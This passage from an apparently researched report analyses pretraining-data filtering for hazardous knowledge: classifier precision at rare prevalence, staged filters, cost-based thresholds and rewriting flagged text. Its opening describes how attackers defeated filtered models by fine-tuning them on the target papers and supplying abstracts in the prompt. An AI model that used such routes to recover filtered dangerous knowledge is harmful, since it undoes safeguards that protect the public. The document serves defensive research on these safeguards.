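A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of target papers, then tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered model scored near chance without the abstract but close to the unfiltered model with it. This gap is important for systems that can search the web, because a search tool may supply what the filter removed.

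Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. Every combination of defenses failed when an attacker first trained the model on the target papers and then also supplied the abstracts.

The team argues that a model with a search tool may offer limited extra help, since its user could run the same searches. This argument is less convincing for technical text, which a model could explain to someone unable to follow it alone. A company that controls access to its model could use the same property to help approved researchers, by connecting the model to a specialist library only for them.

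Filtering also appears to work better on facts than on behavior. The team tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. That model was more likely than a counterpart trained on unfiltered text to comply with harmful requests after seeing examples of compliance in the prompt. The team speculates that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular facts.

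### What developers report about their own models

Companies have published less about the filters they use on their own models. By August 2025, developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. OpenAI, for example, did so in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the document that describes the models and their safety tests. According to *Deep Ignorance*, none of the developers had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they tested the result. EleutherAI attributes the lack of detail to competition and to the risk of copyright lawsuits over training data.

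Anthropic's experiment is more informative than a sentence in a model card, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether any released Claude model used their filter.

Reflection lists pretraining data filtering among the safety measures for Beam, its open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for adult content and personal data that don't yet extend to individual harms. It doesn't give the share of text removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model. A reader who saw only the words "pretraining data filtering" might wrongly assume that the company had filtered out text about weapons.

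Reflection did publish extensive tests of what Beam knows. On the text-only part of a test of practical virology, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material, Beam answered 52% of questions correctly, compared with 21% for human experts. It tied for third among 13 open models. Reflection still rates the biological risk from releasing Beam as limited, because it judges releases by whether they add to the risk from comparable open models.

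Outsiders can run such tests on any open-weight model, but a single model's score can't show what a filter did. A low score might reflect a weak model or one trained to refuse, and a high score might have been even higher without filtering. Measuring the filter's effect requires a second model that differs only in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* released its code and 18 models, including filtered and unfiltered versions, so other researchers can repeat the knowledge tests and the attacks, but it withheld the filtered training data as a precaution.

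Training a second Beam would take more than 100 times as much compute as training one of these models, so it is reasonable not to expect a full-size comparison from every developer. But a developer could train two much smaller models, one with its filter and one without, and publish both models' scores and the share of text removed without revealing what the filter looks for.

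## What changes when the target documents are rare?

By the teacher's scores, about 9% of the pages in FineWeb-Edu's test sample were educational. Text that would help someone build a weapon is probably far less common. A classifier that works well when its target makes up 9% of documents can be nearly useless when the target makes up 0.01%, even if it recognizes the target equally well in both cases.

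### One classifier at several prevalences

Suppose a corpus contains *N* documents, and a share *p* of them are targets. A classifier with recall *r* flags *prN* targets. If its false-positive rate is *f*, it also flags (1 − *p*)*fN* harmless documents. Precision is the number of flagged targets divided by the number of all flagged documents, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

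As an illustration, take a classifier whose precision and recall are both 82% at a prevalence of 9%. Solving the formula for *f* gives a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. If only 1 document in 10,000 is a target, the same recall and false-positive rate give

0.0001 × 0.82 / (0.0001 × 0.82 + 0.9999 × 0.018) ≈ 0.005

or a precision of about 0.5%. The classifier would flag more than 200 harmless documents for each hazardous one. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, such as FineWeb, that would be about 270 billion harmless tokens, a fifth as much text as the whole of FineWeb-Edu.

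FineWeb-Edu's actual student does somewhat worse than this. Hugging Face's published counts give a recall of 62% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%. The table applies both sets of error rates to rarer targets.

| Prevalence | Precision, illustration | Precision, FineWeb-Edu's student |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 82% | 76% |
| 1% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Once targets are rare, precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence. To keep precision constant, a developer has to reduce the false-positive rate by about the same factor as prevalence falls. If 1 document in 10,000 is a target, the illustrative classifier can wrongly flag only about 1 in 12,000 harmless documents if half of its flags are to be correct.

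A hazard classifier may well have a lower false-positive rate than an educational one, because most web pages look nothing like a weapons manual. The student's errors give some idea of how much this could help. Of its 834 false positives, 764 were pages that the teacher had scored 2, just below the threshold. The student wrongly flagged 7.4% of the pages scored 2, but only 0.2% of those scored 0 or 1. Even if every harmless document were as easy to classify as the pages scored 0 or 1, precision would be only about 3% when 1 in 10,000 documents is hazardous.

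The hypothetical classifier described earlier, which had learned only the vocabulary of a specialist field, has the same problem. Its recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 0.1% looked excellent, but at this prevalence only about 8% of the documents it flags would be dangerous.

### How common is hazardous text?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about weapons but published no estimate of how much of it their corpus contained. Estimates for other kinds of harmful text range from a few percent to a few hundredths of a percent, depending largely on the definition and the method.

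*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest definition. The Microsoft team had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. A page was "toxic" if it promoted or enabled harm in any of five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Pages that discussed the same subjects neutrally, such as news reports or medical advice, were "topical".

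| Corpus | Toxic, all areas | Toxic, illegal activities only | Topical, all areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

Topical pages are easy for a harm filter to mistake for toxic ones, and they are about three times as common as toxic pages in the two filtered corpora. Mendu and colleagues attribute part of this to quality filters, which remove many shopping pages and so leave a larger share of news, health and law. Running a quality filter first may therefore leave the hazard filter with a harder mix of documents.

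These percentages are shares of pages that a model flagged, which can differ from the true prevalence. The flagged share is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

so when targets are rare, it may consist mostly of false alarms. The team's own test suggests how large the error could be. Of 491 pages that experts had labeled, 21 were toxic pages about illegal activities. GPT-4o's precision and recall on them were both 77%, which works out at about 16 correct flags and 5 false alarms among the other 470 pages, a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for all of the 0.7% to 0.9% in the table. The real rate on the web should be lower, because the team chose most of the test pages for their connection to some kind of harm. But the test can't show how much of the reported share is real.

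Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, checked their flags more thoroughly. They took 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and asked four language models whether each document was extremist. They used three definitions:

- the British government's, which concerns ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy others' rights or replace liberal democracy;
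- one based on the belief that a group's survival requires hostile action against outsiders;
- one that lists traits of extremist movements, such as intolerance and a readiness to use political violence.

Using the British definition, the models flagged between 195 and 587 documents. Using the definition about hostility to outsiders, they flagged between 301 and 1,356. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every flagged document and confirmed only 286 of the 1,356 that Llama 3.3 70B had flagged. If GPT-4o mini was right, Llama had wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of all the documents, yet nearly four-fifths of its flags were wrong.

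Finally, an expert on extremism read 30 texts that had passed both checks. Ten contained extremist narratives, and six were hate speech without such narratives. Others included news reports and partisan writing. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the full sample contained about 100 extremist or hateful documents, or 1 in 2,000. They call this a lower bound because they could not count the documents that the models missed. The estimate is also imprecise because the expert read only 30 texts. If 16 of 30 qualify, the 95% confidence interval for the share of passing texts that are extremist or hateful runs from about 36% to 70%.

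Different methods can disagree even more. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that the 2023 study found 0.01% of C4 documents toxic with a word list and 5.75% with a classifier. C4's developers had already filtered the corpus by keyword, so a low count from a word list is unsurprising. The classifier judged each sentence separately, and one toxic sentence was enough to count the whole document as toxic, which multiplies false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless sentence in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 4% of harmless 40-sentence documents (1 − 0.999<sup>40</sup>). A hazard filter that scores long documents in parts has the same problem, though with fewer and larger parts.

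The closest available estimate of how common weapons-related knowledge is comes from the labels in *Deep Ignorance*, which imply roughly 1%. Those labels covered a stand-in topic and included borderline cases. Text that gives real help with a weapon is a much narrower class. Changing the definition of hazardous text could change the estimate by a factor of 100, so a developer has to settle the definition before estimating how much of it there is.

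### How many targets does a random sample contain?

The teacher-student scheme begins with a random sample, which works well when the target is common. Penedo and colleagues labeled 460,000 pages for FineWeb-Edu, and if 9% were educational, they had about 41,000 educational examples. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample of the same size would contain about 46 target documents. A student model could hardly learn from so few examples how hazardous text varies across formats and styles.

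Most of the documents labeled hazardous might be harmless. If the teacher wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pages, as Llama 3.3 apparently did in the Dolma sample, it would add about 2,300 false targets to the 46 real ones. A student trained on these labels would learn mainly from the teacher's mistakes. Such mistakes can be strange. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), one of the small Llama models tested as judges of harmful content gave a page about motorized sunglasses a danger score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

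A developer can correct these labels by having a stronger model or an expert reread the roughly 2,300 flagged pages. Finding the targets that the teacher missed is much harder, because they are scattered among more than 450,000 other pages.

Testing the finished classifier is even harder. FineWeb-Edu's developers held back about 50,000 pages for testing. If 1 page in 10,000 were a target, a test set of that size would contain 5 targets on average, and 2 or fewer about 12% of the time. If it contained exactly 5 and the classifier found them all, the measured recall would be 100%. The 95% confidence interval would still run from about 48% to 100%, because a classifier with a true recall of 48% would also find all five 2.5% of the time (0.48<sup>5</sup>). If the classifier found four of the five, the interval would run from about 28% to over 99%.

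When a classifier finds all *n* targets, the lower end of the interval is

0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The table shows how many target documents a developer needs for a useful result and how many random pages someone would have to label to find them.

| Targets in the test, all found | Lower end of the interval for recall | Random pages needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 50,000 |
| 20 | 83% | 200,000 |
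| 72 | 95% | 720,000 |
| 367 | 99% | 3.7 million |

A large model could label that many pages, but the test would then measure agreement with the model. Experts couldn't read them all, so Nikolaev and Mattheis gave up on measuring misses. If their models had missed as many extremist documents as they found, a random sample of 1,000 rejected documents would have had about a 60% chance of containing none.

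The usual solution is targeted sampling, which looks for examples where they are likely to be. It finds many more target documents, but a developer has to weight the results by how often each kind of document occurs in the corpus before using them to estimate recall over the whole corpus. Mendu and colleagues, for example, used a deliberately broad prompt to reduce a million pages to about 50,000 candidates, then chose pages from each subject for experts to label. They had first tested the prompt on about 200 relevant pages found with search engines, and it caught them all. This result may not extend to other relevant pages, because the pages that search engines return for obvious queries may be the easiest to recognize.

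### Making a few examples count for more

Maini and colleagues also had too few harmful examples when training a classifier to score harmful content from 0 to 5, because most of their FineWeb sample scored 0. They added 9,000 toxic texts from outside the corpus to 30,000 FineWeb pages, drawn in equal parts from the forum 4chan, a collection of toxic statements and a set of online comments. The added texts gave the classifier more harmful examples, but forum posts and comments differ from most FineWeb pages in length and tone, so it may have learned those differences too.

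They also gave errors on unsafe examples more weight in training, by a factor of 100 for the larger classifiers. In a classifier with two classes, a weight of *λ* changes a well-calibrated probability *q* to

*λq* / (*λq* + 1 − *q*)

With *λ* = 100, a document with a 1% chance of being unsafe receives a score of about 50%. A developer who removes everything scoring above 50% therefore removes everything with at least a 1% chance of being unsafe. This raises recall, as Maini and colleagues intended, but also causes more false alarms. The weighting adds no new information, however. If a developer has 46 examples of hazardous text and counts each one 100 times, the classifier still has only 46 distinct examples to learn from.

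Maini and colleagues raised recall further by scoring each document with both an embedding classifier and a language model and keeping the higher score. Nvidia had combined its quality classifiers in the same way. In Maini and colleagues' published confusion matrices, the combination scored more documents as more dangerous than their reference labels, mainly documents whose correct score was 0. When nearly every document in the corpus should score 0, even a small increase in the error rate for those documents adds many false alarms.

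### Why not remove a fixed percentage?

Quality filters often keep a fixed percentage of documents. DCLM's filter keeps the top 10%, and Nemotron-CC sorts pages into buckets of 5%. This is sensible because the developer needs a certain amount of text, and a page just below the cut-off is nearly as useful as one just above it. If a crawl contains fewer good pages than expected, the filter keeps some that are slightly worse.

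A rare class has no such gradual decline to rely on. If a developer removes a share *q* of documents and the prevalence is *p*, recall can't exceed *q*/*p* and precision can't exceed *p*/*q*, however good the classifier is. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000:

- Removing 1% of documents would take out at least 99 harmless documents for every hazardous one, or about 150 billion tokens of FineWeb in total.
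- Removing 0.005% would leave at least half of the hazardous documents in the corpus.
- Removing exactly 0.01% could in principle be perfect, but only if the classifier ranked every hazardous document above every harmless one and the developer knew the prevalence.

Nemotron-CC's buckets would be far too coarse to isolate hazardous text. Even if all of it landed in the top 5% of documents, 99.8% of that bucket would still be harmless.

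The share of hazardous text also differs between sources. A collection of research papers may contain far more of it than a collection of recipes, so removing the same percentage from both would miss hazardous papers while discarding harmless recipes. A fixed score threshold removes a larger percentage from sources where more documents score above it. In *Deep Ignorance*, a classifier threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of documents from the main pretraining data but 2.02% from the annealing data, which contained many more research papers.

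A percentage can still be useful for deciding how many documents to examine more closely. If a developer has the resources for a better model to read 10% of the corpus, it makes sense to send that model the 10% most likely to be hazardous, because a harmless document in that group may still be kept.

### Filtering in stages

Suppose a cheap first stage passes 10% of documents on for further checks and keeps the other 90% in the corpus. If it passes on 98% of the hazardous documents, the prevalence among the documents it passes on is

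0.98*p* / 0.10 = 9.8*p*

which is nearly ten times the original. At 1 in 10,000, it rises to about 1 in 1,000. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* works at roughly these rates.

The next table adds two more stages. The classifier has the error rates from the illustration above, and the large model at the end has an assumed recall of 95% and false-positive rate of 1%.

| After this stage | Share of corpus still flagged | Hazardous share of flagged documents | Total recall |
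|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Term list | 10% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Classifier | 0.19% | 4.3% | 80% |
| Large model | 0.009% | 81% | 76% |

Precision improves at each stage, from 4.3% after the classifier to 81% after the large model. Recall can only fall, because hazardous documents missed at one stage never reach the later ones. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage (0.98 × 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.76), so together the three stages miss nearly a quarter of the hazardous documents, even though each may look good alone.

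The large model would need little compute because so few documents reach it. At about 700 tokens a page, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens make up about 21 billion pages, and 0.19% of these is about 40 million. A 70-billion-parameter model could read those pages in about 2,700 H100 hours, by the arithmetic used earlier for FineWeb-Edu's teacher. Scoring the whole corpus with the student took 6,000 hours. The instructions would add to the large model's hours, but the total would remain modest.

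The first stage also makes labeling more productive. A sample of 460,000 documents it flags would contain about 450 hazardous ones, compared with 46 in a random sample of the same size.

These calculations assume that the classifier's false-positive rate stays at 1.8% on the documents that the term list passes on. The rate will probably be higher, because those documents look the most like the target. In the worst case, every harmless document that the classifier would have wrongly flagged contains the listed terms. The false-positive rate would then be ten times as high, about 18%, and precision would be no better than without the list. The list would still save computing time, but it can improve precision only by excluding harmless documents that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

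A filter's precision can be much lower on the web than on a test set. The term list's precision was 44% in a test where 36% of the documents were targets, but only about 11% on web documents, judging by the teacher's labels.

High recall in the first stage is also very hard to verify. If the stage passes on 98% of hazardous documents, only about 1 in 450,000 of the documents it leaves in the corpus is hazardous. If its recall is only 80%, the figure is about 1 in 45,000. Someone who carefully read 100,000 of those documents would find no hazardous ones about 80% of the time in the first case and about 11% of the time in the second. Even after that much reading, finding none would be some evidence that recall is high, but far from proof.

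## Where should a hazard filter's threshold be set?

A developer can set a quality filter's threshold by comparing benchmark results, as Hugging Face did when it chose the threshold with the highest benchmark average. That average reflects both kinds of error, because a model gets slightly worse whether the filter lets in a poor page or discards a good one. With a hazard filter, a missed document makes the model more dangerous and a false alarm makes it less useful, and no benchmark measures both, so the developer has to decide how many harmless documents to give up to catch one more hazardous one.

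### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a classifier's score is a calibrated probability, which means that about 5% of the documents it scores at 5% really are hazardous. Let *q* be a document's score, *C*<sub>fn</sub> the cost of a miss (a false negative) and *C*<sub>fp</sub> the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Keeping the document costs *q* × *C*<sub>fn</sub> on average, and removing it costs (1 − *q*) × *C*<sub>fp</sub>. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

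*q* > *C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *C*<sub>fn</sub>)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is a 50% probability that the document is hazardous. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the developer should remove many documents that are almost certainly harmless.

Every document the filter removes has at least the threshold probability of being hazardous, so the removed share of the corpus can't exceed the prevalence of hazardous documents divided by the threshold. The table assumes that 1 document in 10,000 is hazardous.

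| A miss costs this many false alarms | Threshold | Most the filter can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% of documents |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

In the last row the threshold equals the prevalence, so the developer keeps only documents that the classifier rates as safer than average. A good classifier would stay far below these limits, because it gives most web pages a score close to zero.

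Weighing the harm of removing a harmless document against the harm of missing a hazardous one takes judgment, and one ratio can't suit every document. Removing a recipe does less harm than removing a clear review of vaccine research, and missing a vague news report does less harm than missing a detailed procedure.

Researchers often pick the threshold that gives the highest F1, which implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which uses medicine as its stand-in topic, did this for most of its experiments. F1 is twice the number of targets caught, divided by the number of items flagged plus the number of targets. Flagging one more item with probability *q* of being a target adds 2*q* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *q* is more than half the current F1. The paper's token classifier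 reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text. If its scores were calibrated, the best threshold would be about 45%, which implies that a miss is only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable for comparing methods but far too lenient for weapons text. It also depends on how good the classifier is, so with an F1 of 0.02, the same procedure would imply that a miss is 99 times as bad.

### Correcting for the training mixture

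Raw scores are rarely calibrated for the corpus, partly because developers train their classifiers on far more hazardous text than the web contains. A classifier that learned from equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents gives probabilities for an equal mixture. The correction is simplest in odds, meaning a probability divided by 1 minus itself. If *s* is the raw score and *p* the true prevalence, then

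true odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the true odds are 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%, so the document is probably harmless. The developer should still remove it if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold for removal is then a probability of about 0.1%. That threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 91%.

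The correction assumes that the hazardous and harmless documents used to train the classifier are typical of those in the corpus. The corrected probabilities are also hard to check. Of 10,000 documents with a true 0.1% probability of being hazardous, only about 10 would be hazardous, and experts would have to read all 10,000 to find them.

Published thresholds are hard to compare for the same reason. *Deep Ignorance* used a threshold of 0.0105, and Chen and colleagues used 0.939, which looks far more lenient. But Chen and colleagues don't report the mix of hazardous and harmless documents in their classifier's training data. If the mix was equal, and 1 in 10,000 of the documents being filtered was hazardous, a document scoring 0.939 would have about a 0.15% chance of being hazardous.

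The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on a mixture in which 34% of documents were targets, but only about 11% of the web documents it then scored were targets. After adjustment for this difference, the threshold score of 0.0105 corresponds to about a 0.26% probability that a document is a target. The true probability may be closer to 1%, because only 11% of the web documents in the training set were targets, and the classifier may have already learned this if it can tell web pages from research papers. The threshold therefore implies that one miss is as bad as about 90 to 380 false alarms. However, the team did not choose it by weighing misses against false alarms. They chose a value that removed about 5% of the annealing data, and tuned the filter as little as possible to avoid overfitting.

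### How much harm does one missed document do?

The harm from missing a document depends on what else the filter has missed, because a model may learn nothing from one document but a great deal from a thousand. The cost rule doesn't account for this, since it treats every miss as equally harmful.

How often a fact appears in the training data affects how well a model recalls it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes work by Kandpal and colleagues in which models answered a question more accurately when the corpus had more documents related to it, and less accurately when the researchers removed those documents before training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, across languages and from early in training.

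It is harder to say how many exposures are enough for a model to learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when models with 360 million parameters trained on text containing invented facts, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. Earlier work on more uniform synthetic text also found near-perfect memorization at 1,000 exposures. Studies of natural text suggest much slower learning, perhaps because they count documents that mention a person or place without stating the fact.

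Small differences in recall can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a model needs 300 exposures to learn a fact. If 500 documents state the fact, a filter with 80% recall leaves 100 of them, too few for the model to learn it. If 5,000 documents state it, the same filter leaves 1,000, and the developer would need a recall above 94% to prevent learning. If 1 in 10,000 documents in a corpus the size of FineWeb were hazardous, the corpus would contain about 2.1 million hazardous documents. A filter with 99% recall would still leave 21,000, enough to state 70 different facts 300 times each.

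Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how the exposures add up. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects into the training data. In two of their three setups, the model was trained on each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. Every exposure immediately made the model more likely to produce the right words, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. The fading slowed with time, with the model losing about the same share of the gain each time the number of steps doubled.

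Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from this. If the gain from one exposure fades completely before the next, the model will never learn the fact. A filter with 90% recall makes the average gap between exposures ten times as long, so it could push some facts past the threshold, and the passages it missed would then do no harm. But Chang and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from fading curves, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how a model's recall of a fact rises with the number of encounters, instead of using a single cut-off.

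Developers also should not assume that 300 exposures are safe for a large model. In the OLMo experiments, models with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than models with 1 billion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses.

### Duplicates and scattered facts

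A classifier gives identical copies of a text the same score, so it catches all of them or none. If a text appears *m* times, missing it could cost up to *m* times as much. Discarding it by mistake costs little more than losing one copy, since the others are redundant. The threshold for such a text becomes

*C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *m* × *C*<sub>fn</sub>)

which for ten copies and a cost ratio of 1,000 is about 0.01%. Training on the same page several times has a similar effect. The developers of Olmo 3 repeated their best pages up to seven times, so a hazardous page that scored well for quality could count as seven misses.

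Removing duplicates before training solves only part of this. Chang and colleagues found that identical copies raised the probability of the right words more than paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about the same. Ten pages that explain one procedure in different words may therefore teach it as well as ten copies of one page, and most deduplication tools would keep all ten paraphrases.

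A model might also put together a dangerous method from documents that are harmless on their own. The evidence is mixed. According to *Language Model Behavior*, models that read in training that a robin is a bird did not become more likely to predict that robins can fly, although they could draw that conclusion when the fact was in the prompt. In Chang and colleagues' tests, exposure helped least when a model had to combine several sentences from one passage, but those gains faded most slowly. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could sometimes combine evidence from separate documents, though not reliably. All of these tests used simple facts and models that are weak by current standards, so they offer little reassurance.

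A filter can also be more effective when a method requires several facts. If a model has an independent 30% chance of learning each of five required facts, it has only about a 0.2% chance of learning all five. However, a user who already knows the missing facts could supply them.

The harm from a false alarm also varies. Losing one paper does little harm while other papers cover the same material, but losing nearly all of them would keep the model from learning the field. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested the effect of removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filtering made models worse at everything, but at large enough scale it also came closer to removing medical ability while preserving other abilities. The paper's explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves some text on other subjects, and a larger model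 can learn those subjects from what remains. A threshold that does too much damage to a small model might therefore be acceptable for a large one.

### Should one classifier be enough to remove a document?

A hazard filter that copied Nemotron-CC's maximum rule would remove a document if any of its classifiers flagged it. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and two classifiers each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with one where they share three-quarters of their misses and half of their false alarms.

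| Remove a document if | Errors | Hazardous documents caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, used alone, flags it | – | 800 | 10,000 | 7.4% |
| Either classifier flags it | Independent | 960 | 20,000 | 4.6% |
| Either classifier flags it | Partly shared | 850 | 15,000 | 5.4% |
| Both classifiers flag it | Independent | 640 | 10 | 98% |
| Both classifiers flag it | Partly shared | 750 | 5,000 | 13% |

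If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second catches another 160 hazardous documents but adds 10,000 false alarms, or about 62 for each document caught. If they share errors, it catches only 50 more, at 100 false alarms each. Adding the second classifier is worthwhile in either case if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but in neither if a miss is only as bad as 50. A third independent classifier would catch only 32 more documents, at about 310 false alarms each, and a fourth only 6 more, at about 1,560 each, so a developer who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should stop at three.

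Taking the maximum of the classifiers' scores selects more text, which helped Su and colleagues. But when targets are rare, almost all the extra text that a second classifier flags is harmless.

Taking the maximum also discards information, because it treats a document flagged by one classifier the same as a document flagged by both. If the classifiers' errors are independent, 1.6% of the documents flagged by exactly one classifier are hazardous, compared with 98% of those flagged by both. A developer who converts the combined evidence into a probability can apply the cost rule directly. One flag is then enough to remove a document if the threshold is below 1.6%, and two are needed if it is between 1.6% and 98%.

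Maini and colleagues published recall figures for the two classifiers they combined. The last column shows what the combined recall would have been if the two classifiers' misses were independent.

| Severity on a scale of 0 to 5 | Embedding classifier | Language model | Either | Either, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 77.5% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| 3 or higher | 68.2% | 52.3% | 74.8% | 84.8% |

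Combining the two helped less with the more dangerous text. Together they missed 25% of it, compared with the 15% they would have missed if their misses had been unrelated. Both used the same scoring instructions, which may have led them to miss the same text. A single Llama model found 78% of this text, more than the two combined, but it also tended to give harmless pages high scores. All these figures treat GPT-4o-mini's labels as correct and cover unsafe content in general, which is much more common than text about weapons.

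Two classifiers can also overlap in what they catch. Chen and colleagues found that adding a list of names to their classifier did not consistently help, and they suggest this is because the classifier may already have caught much of the harmful text containing those names.

### How Anthropic compared thresholds

Chen and colleagues filtered the corpus at several thresholds, trained models on the results, and plotted each model's hazardous knowledge and useful ability relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. They did not assign penalties to individual documents. An overly strict threshold mainly reduced useful ability in chemistry and biology.

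The paper gives exact scores for hazardous knowledge only at its chosen threshold, 0.939, and plots the results for other thresholds as curves. The curves show a trade-off, but readers can't calculate from them precisely how much more knowledge a stricter threshold would have removed or what would have been lost in exchange.

This approach accounts for much of what the cost rule leaves out, because a trained model already reflects the effects of duplicates, forgotten facts and redundant papers. It still requires a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Choosing a threshold that causes no significant loss of useful ability gives usefulness very high weight, and a developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm might well accept a small loss of ability in biology. Whether a loss counts as significant also depends on the test, since a short or noisy test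 can miss a real decline.

Training a model at every possible threshold would be expensive, so a developer could use the cost rule to narrow the range. For example, the developer could calculate the thresholds for cost ratios of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, then train models at only those three.

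## Should flagged documents be dropped, given less weight or rewritten?

A developer can do four things with a document that a filter has flagged. The simplest is to remove it. The developer can also sample it less often, so that it makes up a smaller share of the training text, or replace it with a version rewritten by a language model. The fourth option is to keep most of the document and withhold only some of its tokens.

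Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* filtered out hazardous text by removing whole documents. Developers of quality filters have more experience with giving documents less weight or rewriting them, because a mediocre page often contains something worth keeping.

### Weighting pages by quality

Su and colleagues used five quality levels to plan the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. For the first 9 trillion, web text made up 59% of the mixture and came from the top three levels. For the last 6 trillion, its share fell to 31%, all from the top level, so medium-quality pages appeared only in the first phase. They gave the two lowest levels, about 30% of the original web text, zero weight, which is the same as dropping them.

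The finished model scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the weighting.

### Rewriting poor pages

Rewriting goes back to WRAP, which Maini, Seto and colleagues described in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). A language model paraphrases web pages, and a new model trains on the paraphrases. According to Su and colleagues, this training lowered perplexity and raised benchmark scores, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters could write good enough paraphrases. The rewriting model can be small because restating a text takes much less knowledge than writing a new one.

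Nemotron-CC used Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite low-quality pages with WRAP's prompt, which asks for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. The model tended to oversimplify long passages, so the team split pages into pieces short enough that each piece and the prompt together had at most 512 tokens. The rewriting turned about 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion.

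To test the result, the team trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Their training mixtures differed only in whether the low-quality pages were original or rewritten.

| Test | Original pages | Rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 36.9 | 41.6 |
| ARC Easy | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| MMLU | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Published average | 52.5 | 54.0 |

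The nine scores other than MMLU average 54.6 and 56.2, so the published averages must have been calculated differently, but the gain is about 1.5 points either way.

Su and colleagues suggest that scores fell on some tests because the rewriting introduced misinformation. They prompted the model for a varied paraphrase in good English without mentioning that it should keep the facts, which may have contributed. They did not check the rewritten pages against the originals, so nobody knows how often this happened. A drop of 1.1 points on MMLU could also be chance, since there was only one training run per version.

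The team wrote four more prompts for high-quality pages, and these do ask for facts and concrete details. They produce question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, extracted knowledge and lists of facts. Together with the Wikipedia prompt, they turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. In a mixture that repeated high-quality pages eight times, replacing four of those repetitions with the generated text raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7 and left MMLU almost unchanged.

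Gold and colleagues rewrote German pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 for educational value, just below their threshold of 2. They used Qwen3-8B to turn each page into an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, chosen at random, which reduced 84 billion tokens to 73 billion. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of rewritten text alone did about as well on German tests as models trained on original pages that scored 2 or higher. The researchers think the text became shorter because Qwen3-8B left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational material. Their main text doesn't describe any check of what else it changed.

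A developer who rewrites hazardous text has to know what the new version still contains.

### Why lower weight doesn't prevent learning

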